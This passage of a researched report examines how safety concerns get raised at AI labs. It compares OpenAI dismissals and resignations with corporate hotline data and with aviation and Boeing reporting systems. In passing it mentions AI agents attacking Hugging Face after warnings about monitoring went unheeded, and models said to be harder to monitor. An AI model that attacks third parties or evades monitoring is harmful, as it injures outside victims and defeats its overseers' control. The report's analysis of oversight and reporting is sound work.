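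David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, was much closer to the company's safety process. By his own account, he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he called the company's culture "broken" and argued that its practice of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes these passages via TechCrunch. Robinson wanted safety standards as strict as those for nuclear power plants.

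OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, according to iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). It had also paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. Neither summary of the essay mentions a report through an internal channel. Robinson complained about how the company makes decisions, and a compliance team that answers to the same leadership could hardly have resolved that.

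### Dismissals with two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI gave sexual discrimination against a male colleague as its reason for the dismissal. She called the accusation "absolutely false". The public evidence doesn't establish whether her opposition led to the dismissal. An anonymous channel would have helped her little, because taking a position on such plans is part of a safety executive's job.

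The other employees in KFGO's headline went public in the same week in February. One researcher quit over the plan to put advertising in ChatGPT and explained in the New York Times that she feared the advertising could be used to manipulate people. An engineer posted on X about the "existential threat" of AI, alluding to lost jobs.

The dispute most directly relevant to reporting began on October 1, 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), the company accused them of handling sensitive information outside company procedures, in some cases involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

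The three gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they also posted publicly, and in posts on X. The dismissals differ in their details:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, with no specifics and nothing in writing.
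- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep the reasoning of AI models readable by humans. He says that he discussed it with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. In the exit call, he was told that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

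Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about models that are harder to monitor to the news site The Information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they add that the story undermined their own work.

OpenAI rejects this account. It told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that the company shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

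Both sides agree that contact with an outside evaluator was involved, but they disagree about whether it broke the rules in force at the time. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, while OpenAI says the policies were clear. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies as they stood that summer to settle this, and OpenAI has published neither.

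It is therefore too early to count the dismissals as proven retaliation, but they could discourage reporting even if OpenAI is entirely right about the facts. Employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell whether they are about to do the same. Wang wrote that the message to remaining employees is that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI had just dismissed Wang, and it would take a survey to learn how many employees share this view.

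Anonymity could not have protected Korbak, Balesni or Wang. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, Balesni's agreement required talking to other companies, and Wang immediately told the executive what had happened. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organizations, to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to keep its promise to host independent evaluators. They do not ask for a better hotline.

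OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. But according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026), the evaluator program the company announced in November looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. An employee who hoped to take a concern to an embedded evaluator may find that the concern falls outside the evaluator's remit.

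### Dissent from people who stayed

Open dissent by current employees has sometimes changed what a lab does. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that favors AI development after some of the company's researchers openly criticized the group. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation toward supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the company's positions to what it sees in its own technology.

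In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a petition calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Their names are known, but signing with so many others exposes each person less than making an individual complaint.

These employees had unusual bargaining power. Top AI researchers are scarce, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a lab has strong reasons to keep them. A contractor who labels data doesn't have this protection. The examples also concern policy and politics, which everyone in the company can see, so employees could object to a political donation without inside knowledge of a particular test.

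OpenAI's tolerance of public criticism seemed to have limits, even for well-placed researchers. On September 11, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. The company dismissed him less than three weeks later, for reasons it says were unrelated.

Other employees have voiced their disagreement anonymously through the press. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

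The sources describe arguments inside the companies, not reports to a hotline. Staff were openly debating whether to release or even train the models, so executives almost certainly knew of the concern. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. It is unclear whether employees' objections led to either measure.

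### The cases by route

The table groups the main cases by the route each concern took. The column on who heard first lists the earliest recipient on public record, though someone else may have heard earlier.

| Route | Case | Who heard first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named memo to the board | Aschenbrenner on security at OpenAI, 2023 | The board | OpenAI dismissed him in 2024; he disputes the reason |
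| Named emails to executives | Two OpenAI employees on monitoring, 2026 | Top executives | No new safeguards, according to the employees; agents later attacked Hugging Face |
| Named opposition by an executive | OpenAI safety executive on erotica, reported in 2026 | Not reported | Dismissal; both sides dispute the reason |
| Named work with outsiders | Korbak and Balesni, 2026 | Managers; in Balesni's case also board members | Dismissal; both sides dispute the reason |
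| Resignation and public statement | Kokotajlo on exit agreements, 2024 | Someone inside OpenAI, according to AIWI | Open letter; OpenAI later published its policy |
| Resignation and public statement | Coxon on the race between labs, 2026 | Not reported | Public support from current colleagues |
| Resignation and public statement | Robinson on OpenAI's culture, 2026 | Not reported | OpenAI defended its safety measures |
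| Open criticism by current staff | OpenAI researchers on a political donation, 2026 | Everyone at once | Brockman dropped the donation |
| Press, with names withheld | Shortened safety tests at OpenAI, 2025 | Not reported | Public exposure |
| Press, with names withheld | Hijacked German wiki, 2026 | OpenAI probably knew already | OpenAI confirmed the incident |
| Press, with names withheld | Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Colleagues, in internal debates | Both companies defended their precautions |
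| Anonymous internal channel | No publicly known case | – | – |

In most of these cases the people in charge already knew the essential facts, either because someone had told them or because they had made the decision that employees objected to. The employees wanted a different decision and went public to pressure the company or to find someone who could overrule it.

The hypothetical engineer's case is different because senior management does not know that the team cut its tests short. An anonymous channel has the most to offer in cases like this, where telling management could be enough to change the outcome. The public record contains no clear example at a frontier lab. There may have been none, or many that never became news.

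### Why the cases give no success rate

If the engineer's report had worked, the lab would have restarted the tests, delayed the release by a week and told nobody outside the lab. Most cases that become public are ones in which something went wrong after the report. This creates selection bias, because whether a case appears in the record depends on whether the report worked, which is the outcome we want to measure.

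Suppose employees at one lab raise 100 safety concerns internally in a year and the lab settles 95, while employees at a second lab raise ten and it settles five. Each lab has five unsettled concerns, and one frustrated employee from each goes to a journalist. The public sees one case from each lab, in which the employee tried the internal channel without success. The labs look identical, although the first settled 95% of its concerns and the second 50%. A third lab, where employees are too frightened to tell anyone their concerns, would produce no public cases and look better than both.

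AIWI's finding that all six named people tried internal channels first has the same limit. It measures how often people who went public had first tried internal channels. A board needs to know how often people who use those channels get a result, and it can't work that out from public cases alone. It would also need a count of the concerns that the lab settled.

Successful anonymous reports are even harder to find than successful named ones. An employee whose named report led to a fix might mention it years later in an interview, but someone who reported anonymously has a reason never to mention it. The last row of the table is empty, which we would expect whether the labs' anonymous channels worked well or nobody used them.

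The public record also leaves out concerns that never surfaced. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged hundreds of former employees from criticizing the company, and a tool for tracing leaks may discourage current ones. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face announced the attack on itself before OpenAI did, and Reuters broke the story of the German wiki. But both incidents had victims outside the lab. A lab can more easily keep a shortened safety test quiet, because the test has no victims until the model causes harm.

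The cases are also a weak basis for comparing labs. OpenAI accounts for six of AIWI's sixteen anonymous cases and Anthropic for far fewer, but that doesn't show that OpenAI handles concerns worse. More of its employees may talk to journalists, or it may be covered by more reporters.

Safety concerns occasionally come to light through a lab's own announcements. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. Routine testing may have been enough to prompt the decision, or an engineer may have had to object in a meeting. It is unclear from the announcement which happened, so the decision cannot be counted as a success for any reporting channel.

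The cases show that certain failures are possible, but not how common they are. The emails before the Hugging Face attack, for example, show that a specific, early, named warning can reach the top of a frontier lab and change nothing. To show how often this happens, labs would have to publish figures on the reports they receive and what became of them, which Koch has asked them to do, according to Transformer. Even those figures would leave out concerns that an engineer mentions informally to a manager, who fixes them the same day.

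## What company hotlines show about anonymous and named reports

Public cases at AI labs leave out concerns that a lab settled quietly. Hotline records from other companies include such concerns, so they show how often employees report anonymously and how often investigators find the reports true. At a typical company, more than half of reports are anonymous. Among reports with enough information to judge, investigators confirm about a third of the anonymous ones and half of the named ones, so anonymous reports are well worth reading. But the largest group of hotline reports is about how colleagues behave, and very few reports resemble a doubt about a safety test.

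### More reports, fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports made at more than 1,000 companies listed in the United States. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotline systems. The researchers could see the type of problem reported, whether the reporter stayed anonymous, how often managers opened the report and how the case ended, but not what the reporter had written.

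Stubben and Welch judged how actively a company used its system by the number of reports, how much information they contained and how often managers looked at them. This is a better measure than the number of reports alone, because a company that installed a hotline only to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act might still receive some reports, but its managers would seldom open them.

The Act requires these systems for complaints about accounting, but only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting or finance. Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9%, followed by illegal or unethical business practices (15.7%), misuse of company assets (11.8%) and workplace safety (8.1%). The share of accounting reports fell after 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act introduced payments for people who report such information outside the company. Some employees may have gone to the government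 instead of the hotline, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the sums were smaller. The opposite result was plausible, since a company with more misconduct should have more for employees to report and more for outsiders to sue over.

Stubben and Welch's explanation is that reports let managers deal with a problem before it grows or outsiders learn of it. If a company removes a supervisor after one complaint of harassment, for example, there may be no second victim to sue. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) concludes that a high number of reports reflects management's effort to address problems early, and does not necessarily mean that a company has more of them.

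The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second goes beyond the data. Suppose a company appoints a good personnel director, who advertises the hotline and trains managers to treat people fairly. Reports would rise because more employees know about the hotline, and lawsuits would fall because managers behave better, even if nobody read the reports. Stubben and Welch adjusted for measurable differences between companies, but the quality of management is hard to measure. In an article that NAVEX reposted, they say that companies that use hotlines more tend to be older and more profitable, so these companies probably differ from the others in further ways.

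The result also can't show that anonymity helped, because the number of reports includes named ones. The same pattern could have appeared at a company where everyone signed their reports.

Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of harm at an AI lab. A lab that cut its safety tests short might break no law and face no fine or lawsuit, so it would look as safe in this kind of study as a lab that finished its tests. A stronger study would open a hotline in randomly chosen divisions of a company before the others and compare how many problems each group found and fixed.

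The study still gives boards a good reason not to aim for few reports. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many executive teams had a stated goal of zero reports, which a company can reach by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

### Tips uncover fraud, but often after a year

Fraud investigations show how problems come to light when a company has several ways of finding them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members described, from 143 countries and territories.

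Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and most of the rest came from customers and vendors. Among people who used a formal reporting system, 46% used a web form, 34% email and 23% a telephone hotline. Those who instead told someone directly most often went to their own supervisor (32%).

Only 14% of the tips were anonymous, far below the share on company hotlines. This doesn't mean that anonymous tips are bad at uncovering fraud, because the two figures cover different kinds of reports. Fraud examiners were describing only tips that led to a proven or suspected fraud, and they included tips made by any route, even a conversation with a supervisor, which can't be anonymous. Hotline records cover every complaint the hotline receives.

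Tips were common, but the median fraud they exposed had already lasted 12 months, compared with seven months for frauds caught by automated transaction monitoring and six for those caught by surveillance and similar monitoring. An AI lab has much less time, because a report about a skipped test is most useful before the model's release. A lab that automatically compared each test plan with the test logs might notice the missing seven days without a report.

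The median fraud lasted 11 months and cost $100,000 at organizations with a formal reporting system, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at those without one. ACFE presents this as evidence that hotlines work, but organizations with hotlines probably have better accounting controls too. The sample also relies on examiners who chose to take part, and it excludes undiscovered frauds.

### Anonymous and named reports in 2025

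NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* has the most recent hotline figures, covering 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organizations with about 77 million employees. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in presenting rising use as good news. It also supplied the data for Stubben and Welch's study, so the two sources partly describe the same customers and don't independently confirm each other. NAVEX's counts are still useful because no comparable public dataset is as large.

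The median organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record, up from 1.57 the year before. A lab with 4,000 employees would receive 66 reports a year at that rate. But the middle 80% of organizations received anywhere from 0.3 to 13.6 reports per 100 employees.

Part of this range reflects what organizations count. Those that log only web and telephone reports had a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, while those that also log emails, letters and conversations with managers had a median of 2.36. A lab that began logging conversations could double its rate even if its employees were no more willing to speak up.

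This benchmark is especially likely to mislead small labs. Organizations with fewer than 2,500 employees had a higher median, 3.27 reports per 100 employees, at least partly because NAVEX leaves out any organization that received fewer than ten reports in the year. An organization with 200 employees therefore appears in the data only if it received at least five reports per 100 employees. A lab of that size with four reports has no reason to think that its staff are unusually silent.

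At the median organization, 55% of reports were anonymous. The share was 71% for web forms, 50% for telephone hotlines and 3% for all other routes, which are mostly conversations.

NAVEX calls a report substantiated when an investigation finds it correct or partly correct. The median substantiation rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones, and these figures have hardly changed in three years. They exclude reports that investigators closed for lack of information. If a lab received 100 anonymous reports, closed 40 as too vague to investigate, and substantiated 34% of the rest, it would have substantiated only about 20 of the 100. NAVEX does not give the share of anonymous reports that organizations close this way, so the difference between named and anonymous reports could be larger than 16 percentage points if all reports were counted.

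Organizations usually acted on reports they confirmed, but the recorded outcome was "no action" in 13.7% of confirmed cases, and in 35.9% at organizations with fewer than 2,500 employees. An employee who expects a report to change nothing is therefore sometimes right, even when investigators confirm the report.

### Why investigators confirm fewer anonymous reports

Anonymous and named reports tend to concern different problems, so we can't conclude from the figures that people who withhold their names are less honest or less careful. The table below shows NAVEX's 2025 results for some common types of report and a few that are relevant to safety. The percentages are based on the pooled reports of all organizations, so large employers affect them more than they affect the medians above.

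| Type of report | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated | Median days to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace civility | 7.90% | 43% | 48% | 31 |
| Harassment | 4.62% | 41% | 45% | 30 |
| Discrimination | 5.59% | 40% | 32% | 32 |
| Retaliation | 1.20% | 31% | 16% | 35 |
| Health and safety | 6.60% | 30% | 64% | 23 |
| Accounting and auditing | 2.28% | 29% | 46% | 40 |
| Misuse of assets | 3.78% | 21% | 74% | 30 |
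| Product quality and safety | 0.69% | 18% | 69% | 36 |
| Data privacy and protection | 5.30% | 8% | 74% | 26 |
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 0.43% | 7% | 83% | 16 |

People withhold their names most often when they complain about how colleagues treat each other, and investigators find many of those complaints hard to confirm. If two people disagree about what one said to the other in private, the investigator may have no other evidence. Someone who reports a missing laptop or a leaked customer file can point to evidence, and usually gives a name. This difference in subject would lower the substantiation rate of anonymous reports even if anonymous reporters were as truthful as named ones.

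Investigators confirmed 39% of web reports and 33% of telephone reports, even though web reports were more often anonymous. If anonymity alone explained the low confirmation rates, we would expect web reports to have the lower rate.

Another likely reason is that an investigator cannot ask an anonymous reporter in person which test was missing. Reporters can often log back in to answer questions, but at the median organization they returned at least once for only 31% of anonymous reports, up from 26% in 2024 but below the peak of 36% in 2019. NAVEX counts any return visit, so the share of reporters who answered a question may be lower.

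The follow-up rate also varied widely, from 9% or less in the lowest tenth of organizations to 53% or more in the highest tenth. This range suggests that anonymous reporting doesn't have to mean a low rate, but it doesn't show what the organizations with high rates did differently. A lab could start by telling reporters, before they close the page, that someone will post questions there within two days and that the case may fail if they don't answer.

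The 16% substantiation rate for retaliation could mean that most people who complain of it are mistaken, but retaliation is also very hard to prove. A manager can nearly always give another reason for a bad review or a dismissal, as the disputed dismissals at OpenAI illustrate. An employee who knew this figure might reasonably doubt that a promise of protection would help, and decide to report anonymously or not at all.

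### Whether recipients believe anonymous reports

Substantiation rates depend partly on how thoroughly companies investigate. If the people who receive reports distrust anonymous ones and investigate them less, they will confirm fewer of them, and the low rate will then seem to justify their distrust.

*Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) reports an experiment in which 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit assessed an allegation of false financial reporting. Some were told that the source was anonymous, and others that the source had given a name. The auditors judged the anonymous allegation significantly less credible.

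Guthrie and colleagues also varied how badly the allegation reflected on the auditors. In one version, the wrongdoer had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, for which internal audit bears some responsibility. In the other, the wrongdoer had got around the controls. The auditors found the first version less credible but assigned more resources to investigating it, so lower credibility doesn't always lead to a weaker investigation. Perhaps they thought a control weakness would reflect worse on them if someone else found it.

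The experiment most often mentioned on this subject is unusable. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described a similar test with 83 experienced members of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's accounts. The test varied whether the allegation was anonymous and how much it threatened the member's own reputation. The paper suggested that an anonymous whistleblower might be less effective than a named one, and the press covered it.

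The journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), James Hunton had produced the data and gave the journal no evidence that they were valid. His university had already found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his coauthors' knowledge. Hunton's coauthor on the retracted paper, Jacob Rose, asked for the retraction. Rose also coauthored the study of internal auditors, but Hunton did not.

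Without that paper, there is much less evidence on directors than on auditors. A lab's board might well discount an anonymous warning that implicates its own directors, but these experiments do not show that it would. The lab could check its own practice by comparing the hours its investigators spend on anonymous and named reports about similar problems.

### Second-hand reports

Managers were 47.7% more likely to confirm second-hand reports, in which an employee passes on something heard from a colleague, than first-hand ones, according to an article in CFO about the research. This is a relative difference, so if managers confirmed 30% of first-hand reports, they would confirm about 44% of second-hand ones.

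*Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (Stubben and Welch, 2019) suggests that people who report second-hand are less likely to be serving their own interests. Someone who describes their own dispute with a manager has a personal stake in the outcome, so the company has to separate the grievance from the problem. A colleague who repeats the story usually has less to gain. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues), a later analysis of more than two million reports, found that managers were also more likely to act on second-hand accounts than on first-hand ones.

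Employees probably hear many rumors and report only the ones that seem serious and well founded, so this result doesn't mean that hearsay is more accurate than observation.

The finding is useful for a lab because accepting second-hand reports lets more people report. Six people know first-hand that the bioweapons tests stopped after three days, but a researcher on another team may hear about it at lunch. If the lab's reporting form doesn't require direct knowledge, that researcher can report it too, and management can no longer assume that one of the six wrote the report.

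### Whether a hotline takes reports away from managers

An anonymous channel brings in some concerns that employees would otherwise keep to themselves. It may also draw reports from people who would otherwise have told a manager, who could have asked questions and acted the same day. Hotline records can't be used to tell these reports apart, because they don't show what a reporter would have done without the hotline.

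Kaplan and Schultz (2007), in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, tested this with 90 evening MBA students, who averaged nearly nine years of work experience. Each student read about three incidents at an imaginary company and rated how likely they would be to report each one, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). About half could report only to management or the internal audit department, while the others could also use an anonymous hotline run by an outside company.

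In one incident, an accountant's boss admits to counting a week of sales in the wrong quarter to meet a target. In another, a purchasing manager seems to be paying fake suppliers. In the third, a computer support worker overhears outside consultants say that tests of a new system went terribly. The bad results would cost the consultants a bonus for finishing on time. When the worker asks about the tests, the lead consultant says the results were great.

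The researchers analyzed only the answers of the 73 students who correctly remembered a key detail about the company. The table shows the average ratings they gave.

| Incident | Would tell management, no hotline available | Would tell management, hotline available | Would use the hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in the wrong quarter | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Payments to invented suppliers | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
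| Misreported system tests | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| All three | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Students who had a hotline were, on average, 0.8 points less willing to tell management. The drop was much smaller for the misreported tests than for the other two incidents, but the difference between incidents was not statistically significant.

The students probably preferred the hotline because it felt less risky to them. On a nine-point scale of trouble, risk and discomfort, those who had a hotline rated anonymous reporting at 3.7 and named reporting at 6.6. They evidently thought anonymous reporting still carried some risk.

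Kaplan and Schultz go further and say that the hotline lowered reporting intentions across all channels. They note that students without a hotline were more willing to tell management about the accounting problem (5.1) than students with one were to use the hotline (4.6). But the students rated each channel separately, so the ratings don't show how likely they were to tell *anyone*, which is what a company needs to know. Suppose seven out of ten employees would tell a manager without a hotline. With one, five still tell a manager, two switch to the hotline, and two who would have said nothing also use it. The number who report rises from seven to nine, even though fewer people tell a manager and the average rating per channel is lower.

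The experiment is therefore good evidence that a hotline draws some people away from named reporting, but not that it reduces reporting overall. It also measured intentions, which don't reliably predict what people do when their own boss is involved. A lab can learn something about its own hotline by adding two optional questions to the form: "Have you told anyone else at the company?" and "Would you have reported this if you had to give your name?"

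Students strongly preferred management to the hotline in the incident with the misreported tests, which looks very similar to the engineer's problem. That preference may not apply to the engineer, whose own manager may have ordered the tests to stop. The consultant in the incident had considerable power but was not the support worker's boss, and students with a hotline rated the personal harm from giving a name at 5.0 out of 9, compared with 7.4 and 7.5 in the other two incidents. In those two, the wrongdoer was the employee's boss, and students who had a hotline rated the hotline slightly above going to the boss's superior.

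Kaplan and Schultz also tested whether a stronger internal audit department would attract more reports. Some students read that the department answered to the board's audit committee and employed certified auditors, while others read that it answered to the chief financial officer and had few certified staff. The stronger department did not attract more reports. Kaplan and Schultz suggest that students may not have understood why these features mattered. Of the 46 students who read about the weaker department, 13 could not correctly say whom it answered to. A lab that sends reports to someone independent should not expect employees to notice unless it tells them plainly and more than once.

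### How much of this applies to AI labs

The NAVEX category closest to AI safety is product quality and safety. Investigators confirmed 69% of these reports, and only 18% were anonymous. These figures offer only limited support for named reporting because they leave out employees who didn't report. If employees who feared for their jobs said nothing, the remaining reporters would mostly be those who felt safe giving their names. The figures may also apply less well to AI labs because NAVEX's customers are mainly in industries such as retail, health care and finance, where a product safety report may concern spoiled food or a faulty part that an inspector can examine.

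Such reports made up only 0.69% of the total. If its reports had the same mix, a lab with 4,000 employees and 66 reports a year would receive about one every two years, and none in roughly six years out of ten. A frontier lab should expect more, since much of its staff works on the product and many think about its dangers. But even if safety reports were four times as common there, the lab would receive about two a year, and the board could learn very little from a drop from two to one.

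Delay is a bigger problem. The median organization took 28 days to close a case in 2025, up from 21 the year before, and product safety cases took 36. If the engineer's report arrived two days before the release, a lab that handled it like an ordinary hotline case would probably confirm it only after the model was in use.

The hotline evidence applies best to the false summary, because an investigator could check it against the test logs much as they would check a falsified expense claim. An anonymous report could contain everything the lab needs, so the reporter would not have to return to answer many questions.

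The hotline evidence applies much less well to the engineer's colleague, who thinks that even ten days of testing would have been too few, because that is a technical judgment and nobody broke a rule. Aviation and hospital reporting systems receive more technical concerns like this than company hotlines do. On a company hotline, an investigator would have to label the colleague's report substantiated, unsubstantiated or lacking in information, and might well choose "unsubstantiated" because the team had followed its plan, even if the colleague was right that the plan was too short.

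## Choosing between anonymous and confidential reporting: aviation, spaceflight and hospitals

Pilots, space engineers and hospital staff often need to report technical hazards that break no rule, so their reporting systems are a closer guide for AI labs than company hotlines are. The largest of these systems, in US aviation, is confidential rather than anonymous. Reporters give their names to a neutral body, which removes the names before anyone with power over the reporters sees the reports. The body can ask follow-up questions without exposing anyone to punishment, but the system depends on a recipient that people trust, and AI labs have no such recipient.

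### Why pilots send their mistakes to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots.

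The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted to collect reports of such near misses and share them quickly. But it also fines pilots and suspends their licenses, and it recognized that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976, and NASA runs it. NASA employs aviation researchers but has no power to punish pilots.

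A report goes through five steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved describes what happened and gives a name and contact details.
2. An analyst who knows that branch of aviation reads the report.
3. If something is unclear, the analyst may call the reporter.
4. The analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter. The part of the form with the name on it goes back to the reporter with a date stamp, as proof of having reported.
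5. NASA adds selected reports to a public database. If a hazard needs correcting, it also sends an alert to an organization with the authority to act.

Under this arrangement the report is confidential for NASA, whose analyst knows the author, and anonymous for the FAA, which doesn't.

The call-back is the main practical advantage over an anonymous form, but most reporters may never get one. When the news organization InvestigateWest interviewed the system's then director, Linda Connell, about ten part-time experts were reviewing every report within three days. Only 20% of reports went through full processing, which included contacting the reporter, though that share may have changed since. Funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept rising. A lab that chooses confidential reporting so that it can ask follow-up questions also has to pay for the staff to do this.

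ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. The monthly average was about 11,000 in the first half of 2025, according to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a foundation for charter operators. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics.

Few reports lead to an alert. NASA issued 36 alerts that February and has issued about 8,150 in fifty years, or roughly one for every 280 of the 2.3 million reports. The other reports are still useful because analysts can find patterns in them. In 1981, for example, they contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. But NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

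ASRS also can't force anyone to correct a hazard, and its voluntary reports don't show how often a hazard occurs. The same uncertainty affects ACSF's own reporting program, where reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF suggested that safety had improved, but also that members might be reporting less.

### What the immunity covers

Pilots have a reason to report their own mistakes beyond concern for others. Under FAA Advisory Circular 00-46F, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to ASRS within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended license. The FAA may still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if three further conditions hold:

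- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

A separate regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using the reports themselves as evidence for a penalty, again with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

The immunity is valuable because pilots have reason to fear the FAA, but it doesn't bind airlines, which can still discipline a pilot if they learn of the mistake another way.

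Engineers and researchers at AI labs, by contrast, have no license that a regulator could suspend, and they fear their current and future employers. A government promise not to punish them would therefore add little, while a rule against retaliation by the lab would matter more.

A lab could copy part of the idea by promising not to discipline anyone who promptly reports their own honest mistake, such as leaving a monitoring system switched off overnight. That promise would not help the engineer whose team cut its bioweapons tests short, because someone else made that decision. Most ASRS reports come from people who were directly involved in an incident, and many describe the reporter's own error. Reporting a manager's decision is harder, so the aviation figures are weaker evidence of how many people would do it.

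### Boeing's Speak Up channel

Aircraft manufacturers also need to hear from their own engineers and inspectors, and Boeing is the closest comparison to an AI lab here. In 2019, the year regulators grounded its 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, Boeing set up an internal channel called Speak Up, which it says has since received thousands of submissions.

In 2020 Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture, and a panel of industry and government experts carried it out for the FAA. The panel reported in February 2024, seven weeks after part of a 737 MAX 9's fuselage blew out in flight. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and workers, and said that employees responsible for checking aircraft questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, 2024).

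Boeing had several reporting channels, but employees found the process confusing and did not trust it to lead to change, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* (2024). The company was promoting three behaviors, "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the FAA-appointed panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening. The Air Current also quotes the panel's warning that missing or late feedback to employees put the whole safety program at risk.

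The panel examined Boeing employees who approve parts of an aircraft's design or production on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but their job is to tell Boeing when something is not good enough. Boeing had reduced interference by changing who manages them. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking used to decide whom to furlough first, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), a summary of the panel's report. Safety researchers at an AI lab have much the same problem, since the company whose models they criticize also sets their pay.

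In September 2024 the FAA said that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, and was tracking each one. Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) describes efforts to build a culture in which everyone feels safe to speak up. Neither these statements of intent nor the number of submissions shows whether employees trust Speak Up more than before.

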